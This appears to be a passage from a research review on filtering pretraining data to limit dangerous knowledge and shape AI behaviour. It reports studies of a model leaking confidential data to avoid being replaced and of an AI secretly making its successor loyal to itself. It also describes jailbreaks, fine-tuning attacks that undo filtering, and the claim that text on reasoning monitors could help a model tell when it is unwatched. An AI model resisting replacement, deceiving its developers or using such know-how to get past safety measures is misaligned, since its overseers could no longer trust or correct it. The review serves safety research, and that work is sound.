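2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough, because a general health feature might also respond to biochemistry.
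3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This is how the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets marked, and not just the last word.

To avoid running Gemma 2 9B over the whole corpus, Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of 128,000 documents this way and used 8.2 million tokens from it to train a smaller classifier. It scores each token using a weighted sum of the internal activity of two language models, each with 224 million parameters, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Its F1 on web text was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a similar classifier built on ModernBERT-large, the general-purpose model behind the *Deep Ignorance* filter. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are noisy.

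Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. By that rule of thumb, scanning a corpus with both small models takes about 8% as much computation as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it, and less than 1% as much as training a 20-billion-parameter model.

### The trade-off with biology

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. At 521 million parameters, they varied how strict the token and document filters were, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology, the nearest retained domain, less than document filtering did.

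On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The models also answered open-ended questions about common health topics, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking answered that bullying and social media were the cause. Because a filtered model can give fluent but wrong answers, a developer would probably also want to train it to refuse such questions.

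### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

The paper's most striking figure is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medicine for token removal at 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering achieved about 30-fold. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

Here *C_f* is the compute used to train the filtered model, *L_f* is its loss on medical text, and *C_b* is the compute at which an ordinary model would reach the same loss. When developers scale text and parameters together, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with roughly 22 million parameters. A model trained with document filtering does about as well as an ordinary model with roughly 330 million.

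An attacker can fine-tune the filtered model instead of training a new one, so the 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute. Moderate differences in loss also produce very large slowdowns. If loss falls with compute as *C*<sup>−α</sup> and α is 0.1, for example, then a doubled loss is a 1,024-fold slowdown. The exact figure is uncertain too, because models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters cover only about a 900-fold range of compute, and the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest of them. The evidence for a large gap between the two methods is stronger than the evidence for either number.

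The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. As models grow, filtered ones improve at medicine more slowly than ordinary ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) withheld whole datasets from models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found the same pattern. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

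It is uncertain whether this trend continues in much larger models. Even five billion parameters is small compared with the 379 billion of the largest *K2-Horizon* model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents that a search tool retrieves for them.

### How much do labelling errors matter?

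To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its labels, so that medical tokens counted as harmless and vice versa. The first few added errors weakened filtering considerably, and later ones made less difference.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, because a large enough model can still learn the subjects the developer wants to keep from what is left. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better trade-off as the models grew, but also worsened performance on everything.

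A sparse autoencoder may lack suitable features for dangerous subjects, so Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of the text it came from. Token classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse. They also used a weak classifier to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents.

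These results are encouraging, but random flips are easier to tolerate than some errors because they scatter mistakes across the corpus. A classifier that consistently missed one branch of the subject would leave whole explanations intact.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that even perfect labels would not entirely solve the problem. Their classifier recognises text that contains medical knowledge, but a developer wants to remove text that makes the model more capable at medicine, and the two only partly overlap. For example, a statistics lesson on false positives might improve a model's diagnoses without mentioning a disease. One possible remedy, which Rathi and Radford leave to future research, is to estimate how much each piece of text contributes to the capability and filter on that estimate.

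### How quickly fine-tuning undoes it

Rathi and Radford measured tamper resistance by fine-tuning their models on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as much text to undo as RMU, the unlearning method. Loss masking took three times as much as RMU, and document filtering took one and a half times as much. Token removal therefore took about nine times as much text to undo as document filtering.

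Glarou and Jaggi built their own version of token removal and found a smaller advantage. Undoing token removal took 1.26 times as much text as undoing document filtering at 113 million parameters, and 2.16 times as much at about one billion. One likely reason is that their document filter was stricter. It caught 99% of medical documents, though more than half of what it removed was not medical, and this left less for a token filter to improve on. In their experiment, token removal also harmed knowledge outside the filter's target more. In the largest model, it raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering.

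Fine-tuning on a small amount of text was enough to undo either method. For the largest model, undoing token removal took 0.23 million tokens, about as much text as a few dozen research papers. However, when the 521-million-parameter model matched the unfiltered model on medical papers, its loss on correct exam answers was still 2.34 higher than the unfiltered model's, down only slightly from 2.64 higher before fine-tuning.

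### Does filtering work on protein models?

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. ESM-2, a widely used family of these models, learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use protein language models for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. A model that predicts the properties of viral proteins well could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

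In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained ESM-2 models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They removed whole sequences, which corresponds to document filtering. Token filtering has no obvious equivalent here, since viral and human proteins are made of the same 20 or so amino acids. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data). The widest removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them (4.8%).

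Filtering again had more effect on larger models. Removing all viral proteins, but not their lookalikes, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest. The loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. The team also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

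The results behind these averages vary widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the largest model. Predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly got worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. A developer worried about a particular virus would need to test the filter on that virus. The team had the resources for only one training run per model, which makes the smaller differences less certain.

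Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored average performance at every model size. The largest model needed at most 1.31 billion tokens, about 0.4% of its pre-training data, which cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time. That price excludes finding the sequences, but most are in public databases.

Maiwald and colleagues found that recovering filtered capabilities took fine-tuning data equal to a larger share of the pre-training data in larger protein models, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it took a smaller share in larger text models. Part of the disagreement arises because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning data a smaller share. Glarou and Jaggi reported absolute counts. As their models grew, the text needed to undo document filtering fell from 0.13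 to 0.10 million tokens, but the text needed to undo token removal rose from 0.16 to 0.23 million.

An attacker without the removed sequences could still make some progress. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. Filtering out some virus families had little effect on the model's performance on others, which suggests that it learns each family mainly from that family's own sequences. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering needs to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. Data controls would restrict sequences that anyone can now download.

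## Does removing harmful text make a model behave more safely?

A model trained without virology papers lacks facts that someone planning an attack would need. Developers also filter training text to make a model less likely to write racist abuse or help with fraud. The evidence that removing harmful text makes a model behave more safely is mixed, and in one experiment the strictest filter produced the least safe model.

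### Training on only the safest text

That experiment appears in *Safety Pretraining*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and two AI companies. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and briefly explain each rating. To cover the whole corpus, they used two cheaper raters: a small classifier trained on 10,000 rated examples, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba language model given the same written instructions as GPT-4o-mini. Each page received the higher of the two scores, because the team cared more about catching harmful pages than about keeping harmless ones.

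The team then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the corpus, and taught each one to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At first, the model pre-trained on the raw text complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, it complied with 38.8%. A model pre-trained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8% after the same fine-tuning.

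*Safety Pretraining* argues that this happens because a model that never sees unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the filter was also extreme. It kept only pages with a score of 0, which discards a lot of history and news along with the abuse, and the paper warns that this loses factual knowledge. The experiment did not test removing only the pages with scores of 4 and 5, which a developer would be more likely to do. The comparison also seems to rest on one model of each kind, so part of the five-point difference could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that removing everything questionable did not help than that it did harm.

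### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

The team's alternative was to keep the difficult subjects and change how the text presents them. They created three kinds of synthetic text:

- **Rewritten pages.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained why the content was sensitive. The team used 12 formats, ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced about 100 billion tokens. One original page showed a postcard of the lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The new version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was.
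- **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team varied the speakers' names and occupations to make the dialogues more diverse.
- **Moral education.** Llama turned these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites, to teach the same lessons outside a conversation.

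The team started with the safest text and added the three kinds one at a time. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 43.8% to 33.6% with rewritten pages, to 25.1% once refusals were added, and to 23.0% with moral education. Because each step builds on the ones before, these figures don't show what any kind of text would achieve alone. In the preprint's text, moral education is described as the largest gain and the final rate is given as 20.0%, but the charts show 23.0%, which makes it the smallest gain. The paper's headline figure of 8.4% also depends on warning tags in the training text and a way of generating answers that avoids those tags.

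The mixture also reduced harmful completions before any post-training. When the team gave the models the beginning of a harmful text to complete, the model trained on raw text complied with 44.1% of the prompts, and the model trained on the mixture complied with 28.8%. The two performed about the same on general tests. The safer model was also no less helpful with 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects, so it had not just learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

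Why the rewritten pages helped is less clear. They restored subjects that the filter had removed, but they also added a lot of text in another language model's measured style, and either change could have made the new model more cautious. Training a model on harmless pages rewritten by Llama would help separate the two explanations.

### Why some toxic text may help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text without rewriting it. They trained models with one billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that any differences between models would not come from having less of it. They trained two models at each level.

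Their argument starts from the way networks represent concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, so researchers can make the output less toxic by pushing the activity the other way. But a network represents more concepts than it has independent directions, and some concepts must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap of concept *i* by its entanglement,

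$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length one. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others. An entanglement near 1 means that pushing on this concept pushes almost as hard on some other one. If toxicity overlaps with informal speech, for example, making the model less toxic will also make it stiff.

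They suspected that rare concepts overlap more because giving a rare concept its own direction does little to reduce the training loss. To test this, they trained a tiny network with four internal dimensions on 12 patterns, some rarer than the rest. The rare patterns had higher entanglement than the others, but it fell towards the others' average as the rare patterns' share of the data grew.

Results from the larger models partly supported this idea. Li, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Adding 25% 4chan text to the training data raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but more heads had very accurate classifiers. This matters for steering, in which the researchers shift the activity of only the 30 best heads away from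 the toxic direction while the model generates text.

The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minorities. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise means the treatment has damaged the model.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean text | Loss, clean text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
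|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

Without steering or further training, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was lower too. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, also worked much better on the 4chan model. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain was less than two points, so the benefit depends a good deal on the method. Steering worked best when 4chan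 text made up 10% of the training data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the steered clean model.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tried a jailbreak that automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. But strong steering also damaged the other model's language more, so these two figures are not fully comparable.

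The study gives developers a reason to test toxicity filters instead of assuming they help, but it does not justify adding 4chan text to a large model. The models were small, they read at most 26 billion tokens, and Li, Chen and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share of 4chan text for themselves. The clean corpus had already been filtered, while an ordinary web crawl may contain enough abuse for a model to learn the concept. If the weights are open, anyone who downloads the model can also turn the steering off, which leaves them with a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean text.

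### Unsafe behaviour from safe text

Even a perfect filter would not guarantee safe behaviour, because a model can combine harmless statements into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where they could control every sentence. The training text contained four kinds of statement:

| | Safe effect | Dangerous effect |
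|---|---|---|
| From drug to effect | Drug A lowers blood pressure. | Drug B causes heart failure. |
| From effect to drug | To lower blood pressure, drug A works. | To cause heart failure, drug B works. |

The researchers counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a dangerous side effect and named a drug that causes it. A patient needs to know that drug B can cause heart failure, but someone who starts from heart failure and asks for a drug may want to poison somebody. The filter removed every statement of the harmful kind. The model could still learn from the safe examples that statements about drugs and their side effects can be reversed, and could then use what it knew about drug B to name it as a cause of heart failure.

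Li, Tang and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on this text and taught them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. But when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the filtered model gave harmful answers to 30.6% of such questions, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so for 43.2%. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

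The experiment uses an artificial world built to make the inference easy. A model needs only one step to get from a side effect to a poison, whereas working out how to alter a virus takes many steps and laboratory experience. Still, the experiment shows why a filter should be judged by what a model can work out from the remaining text rather than by the text it removes.

### Adding safety verdicts to the text

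The remedy proposed in *Beyond Safe Data* is Safety Reflection Pretraining, which gives the model constant practice at judging what it has just read or written. It works as follows:

1. A program splits each training document into segments of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible.
2. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, judges each segment.
3. The program inserts the verdict after the segment. A safe segment gets the word "Safe", and an unsafe one gets "Unsafe" and a category such as violence, followed by a marker that ends the text.
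4. During post-training, the model learns from example answers with verdicts in the same format, including one on the user's request before the answer begins.

The finished model writes these verdicts as it answers, and it has learned to stop after an unsafe one. An attacker who tricks it into starting a harmful answer may therefore not get the rest. The warning tags in *Safety Pretraining* serve a similar purpose, but they appear at random places in unsafe text, so they do not teach the model to judge the preceding passage.

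In the artificial world, the two attacks succeeded 30.6% and 43.2% of the time with filtering alone. The method reduced these rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75%. Li, Tang and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages with verdicts added. They compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same pages and with SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*. All three refused nearly all direct requests. The model trained with verdicts was the hardest to jailbreak, whether the attacker wrote the start of the answer or searched for a string that would make the model comply. After fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while each of the others complied with more than 75%.

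SafeLM had different training data and different post-training, so its poor result is weak evidence about rewriting. A fairer comparison is with a model that saw verdicts only in post-training. It recognised 80% of unsafe answers, while the model that also saw verdicts in pre-training recognised 91% but raised slightly more false alarms. The model that saw verdicts only in post-training also stopped writing them sooner under harmful fine-tuning. The team repeated the comparison at four sizes, from 135 million to four billion parameters, and the model with verdicts in pre-training resisted jailbreaks better at every size. The difference in recognising unsafe answers shrank as the models grew, so a large model may need verdicts only in the last part of pre-training.

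The resistance to fine-tuning depends heavily on who controls the model. The 7% figure assumes that customers fine-tune it through the developer's own service, where the developer can mix some of its own training examples (30, for instance) into the customer's data and start every answer with the token that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and from zero to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid both measures, and Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem for open models.

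### How the filtered models fared against other attacks

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two models from *Safety Pretraining* to test whether filtering for harmful behaviour lasts as well as filtering for biology had in their own experiments. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters and had been instruction-tuned, but one was trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The team attacked each model as it was, and again after adding various post-training defences.

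In the fine-tuning attacks, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for about 1,200 steps. On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant. They did much worse against few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several examples of an assistant answering harmful requests and the model tends to continue the pattern. O'Brien and colleagues did not establish why. One possibility is that a model that has seen little harmful text is worse at recognising that the examples are harmful.

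Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful examples, worked better than filtering. Training the models to answer harmful requests with plausible but wrong instructions was largely ineffective. The team cautions that results from such small models may not apply to the best current ones. Even so, the results contrast clearly with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering did make models resistant, and it seems to be much easier to teach a model to comply with harmful requests than to teach it a science.

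### Traits that a filter cannot see

The methods so far all judge text by its content. But a language model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first described this in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write number sequences, then removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

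Numbers make up little of a pre-training corpus, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the animal was a dolphin, this copy preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles, two or three points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

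Gisler and colleagues also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults about dolphins. The copy trained on these paraphrases still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. This is a problem for anyone who uses one model to rewrite harmful text for another, because a filter that checks the meaning of the rewritten text would find nothing wrong. They suggest that developers record which model wrote each text and test that model for unwanted traits.

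Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only added parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and vanished when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. In one setting, the student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions were the same in training and testing, but in only 13% when the test left them out, compared with 9% for the original model.

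In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the trait passed between base models, which have had no post-training, even when they trained all the parameters. It also passed, though much more weakly, between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any comparable student of an unbiased teacher, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two belonged to different model families, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

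In another experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's output with one drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurred overall. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in the smaller models, but at most 36% remained in a larger model family. This helps explain why filters miss the signal, since a filter that reads documents one at a time has little chance of noticing frequencies across thousands of them.

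The practical risk for pre-training is uncertain, because all these experiments fine-tuned an existing model on the output of a single teacher. A web corpus mixes text from millions of people and many models, which should dilute any one model's traits. The risk is probably greater when a developer uses one model to write billions of tokens of training data for a successor from the same family. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks, despite a keyword filter and a check by a language model, but it also presents a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

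### Removing text or explaining it

The case for removing text is strongest when the danger lies in precise facts that a model cannot easily guess, such as a laboratory protocol. Adding context to such text does little good, because a rewritten virology paper that warns of the risks but keeps the protocol is as useful to an attacker as the original. *Safety Pretraining* rewrites text in a way designed to preserve information, which suits a page on lynching but not one on growing a pathogen.

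Most harmful behaviour does not depend on rare facts. Any model with basic knowledge of banks and the ability to write a persuasive letter can write a fraudulent email, and no practical filter will remove either. The developer has to rely on the model to recognise the request and refuse it, and learning to recognise such requests takes examples. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities.

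Rathi and Radford offer another reason for the difference. When a developer has filtered out medicine, refusal training only has to teach the model to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxicity is harder because abusive posts use words that the model has also seen in harmless contexts. Even for knowledge, though, the way a developer removes text affects how well the model behaves later. In their experiments, refusal training on the filtered subject worked better after token filtering than after no filtering. It worked worse after document filtering, and the models also refused ordinary, harmless requests.

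Filtering does not always remove knowledge. In the drug experiment, the model recovered the missing statements from harmless ones because they were easy to infer, and a more capable model may be able to infer real scientific facts in the same way. The evidence for exposure comes from models with at most four billion parameters, and the most successful method gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning once the attacker controlled the weights. When a company offers a model only through its own service, exposure with context looks better than removing everything unpleasant, but neither approach has yet been shown to make good behaviour last once the weights are published.

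Some text can affect both what a model knows and how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) favours exposure for shaping behaviour, but suggests that developers may still need to filter detailed discussions of how they monitor a model's written reasoning. These discussions contain technical knowledge that a model could use to work out when nobody is watching and change its behaviour.

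## Does text about AI affect how a model behaves?

Some of the text that models learn from is about AI, including science fiction, news and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on these accounts to predict what an AI would do next. If many of them describe AIs that lie or refuse to be switched off, training on them could make a model more likely to do the same. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in the essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), and it is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner has called it "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

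### Four versions of the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens in mid-training. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text.
- **Filtered:** the same text without almost any discussion of AI.
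- **Misaligned documents added:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly.
- **Aligned documents added:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The keyword filter removed 9.3% of the pre-training data. It deleted any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It therefore removed neutral and favourable accounts of AI as well as frightening ones. One deleted document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking.

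The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety, 2,671 based on articles and podcasts and 1,503 on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options. A model that guessed at random would score 50%.

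For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind, such as news stories, research papers, lectures or film plots, about an AI in a similar situation. The aligned documents often describe the AI considering the bad action and explain why it decides against it. The team generated no documents for the textbook questions, so it could check whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the training text.

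### What removal and addition each achieved

The table gives misalignment rates in per cent. All the models went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

| Training text | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
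| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Filtered, aligned documents added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 12.8 |

Adding aligned documents helped much more than removing text about AI. On the article questions, removal alone lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training, and addition alone lowered it by 36. With the aligned documents included, removal lowered the rate by only another five points, and after post-training it no longer helped.

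In an early version of the study, which the team posted online for comment, the only main model trained on aligned documents also had its other training text filtered. Several readers asked what the documents would do without the filter, so the revised version added the unfiltered model whose rate fell from 45% to 9%.

Even the 14-point effect of removal may be an overestimate. A model that always picks the first option scores 50%, because half the prompts put the bad action first. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so part of its high rate of bad actions may reflect trouble with the format. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave and gave answers closer to random.

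The misaligned documents test the hypothesis most directly, and their effect depended heavily on when they were added. Spread throughout training, they raised the rate by six points on the article questions and hardly at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model behaved better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the finding that some 4chan text makes toxicity easier to suppress. But when the team added the misaligned documents only at the very end of training, the rate on the article questions rose to 73.5%, and it was still 45.7% after post-training.

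The benefit of the aligned documents shrank after post-training but remained large. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code changed these rates little. In the early version of the study, similar fine-tuning returned the unfiltered model to its original rate, so the effect of further fine-tuning seems to depend on the details of training.

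The aligned documents also lowered the average score on seven general tests from 49% to 45%, with drops of 11 points on easy science questions and on everyday physical reasoning. The team could afford only one training run per model, so some of this may be chance.

### Do the documents teach the test?

If a model is trained on documents about the same situations that a test covers, its score may overstate how well it behaves in other situations. The textbook questions partly guard against this. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about similar risks, so good results on the textbook set do not show that a model would behave well in a realistic situation.

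One reader of the early version guessed that much of the effect came from the documents' resemblance to the questions. The team's own experiments give this some support. They tried two other kinds of positive text in mid-training: public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous being identified only by a new token. Both worked much less well than the documents based on the questions. The team concedes that similarity to the questions may be the main reason.

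The paper also offers another explanation, that stories consist mostly of plot and scenery. In reply to the reader, the team estimated that the stories about the virtuous being contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how to behave. An experiment that held this density constant while varying the resemblance would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

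### Would the same documents work later in training?

The same reader suspected that the content of the documents mattered more than when the model was trained on them, and asked what would happen if an ordinary model were trained on them after pre-training. The revised paper reports a similar experiment. Tice and colleagues trained the finished unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them from aligned documents. Its misalignment rate on the article questions fell to 0.9%, lower than that of the model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout training. After post-training, the two models' rates were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore does not require including the documents from the start, though the paper did not test the same material as chat-style fine-tuning.

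Other teams have compared training on documents with training on conversations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained some models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it wants its models to behave, and others on conversations made from those documents. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77%, compared with 40% for instruction tuning. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

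Documents and conversations may work best together as training data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning two models on identical conversations that expressed a preference for cheeses such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American culture. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

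The researchers then tested whether training on documents could make a model accept being replaced. In the test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can cause harm to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. Training on documents that explain why a model should not cling to its own existence, and then on conversations that demonstrate good behaviour, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, the second model did almost as well without the documents, so their main benefit for that model may be to reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

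### What happened in larger models

The most direct follow-up is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which used a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on the same amount of misaligned documents. A third copy received neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

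On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three did well. In chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents. In tests where the models used tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

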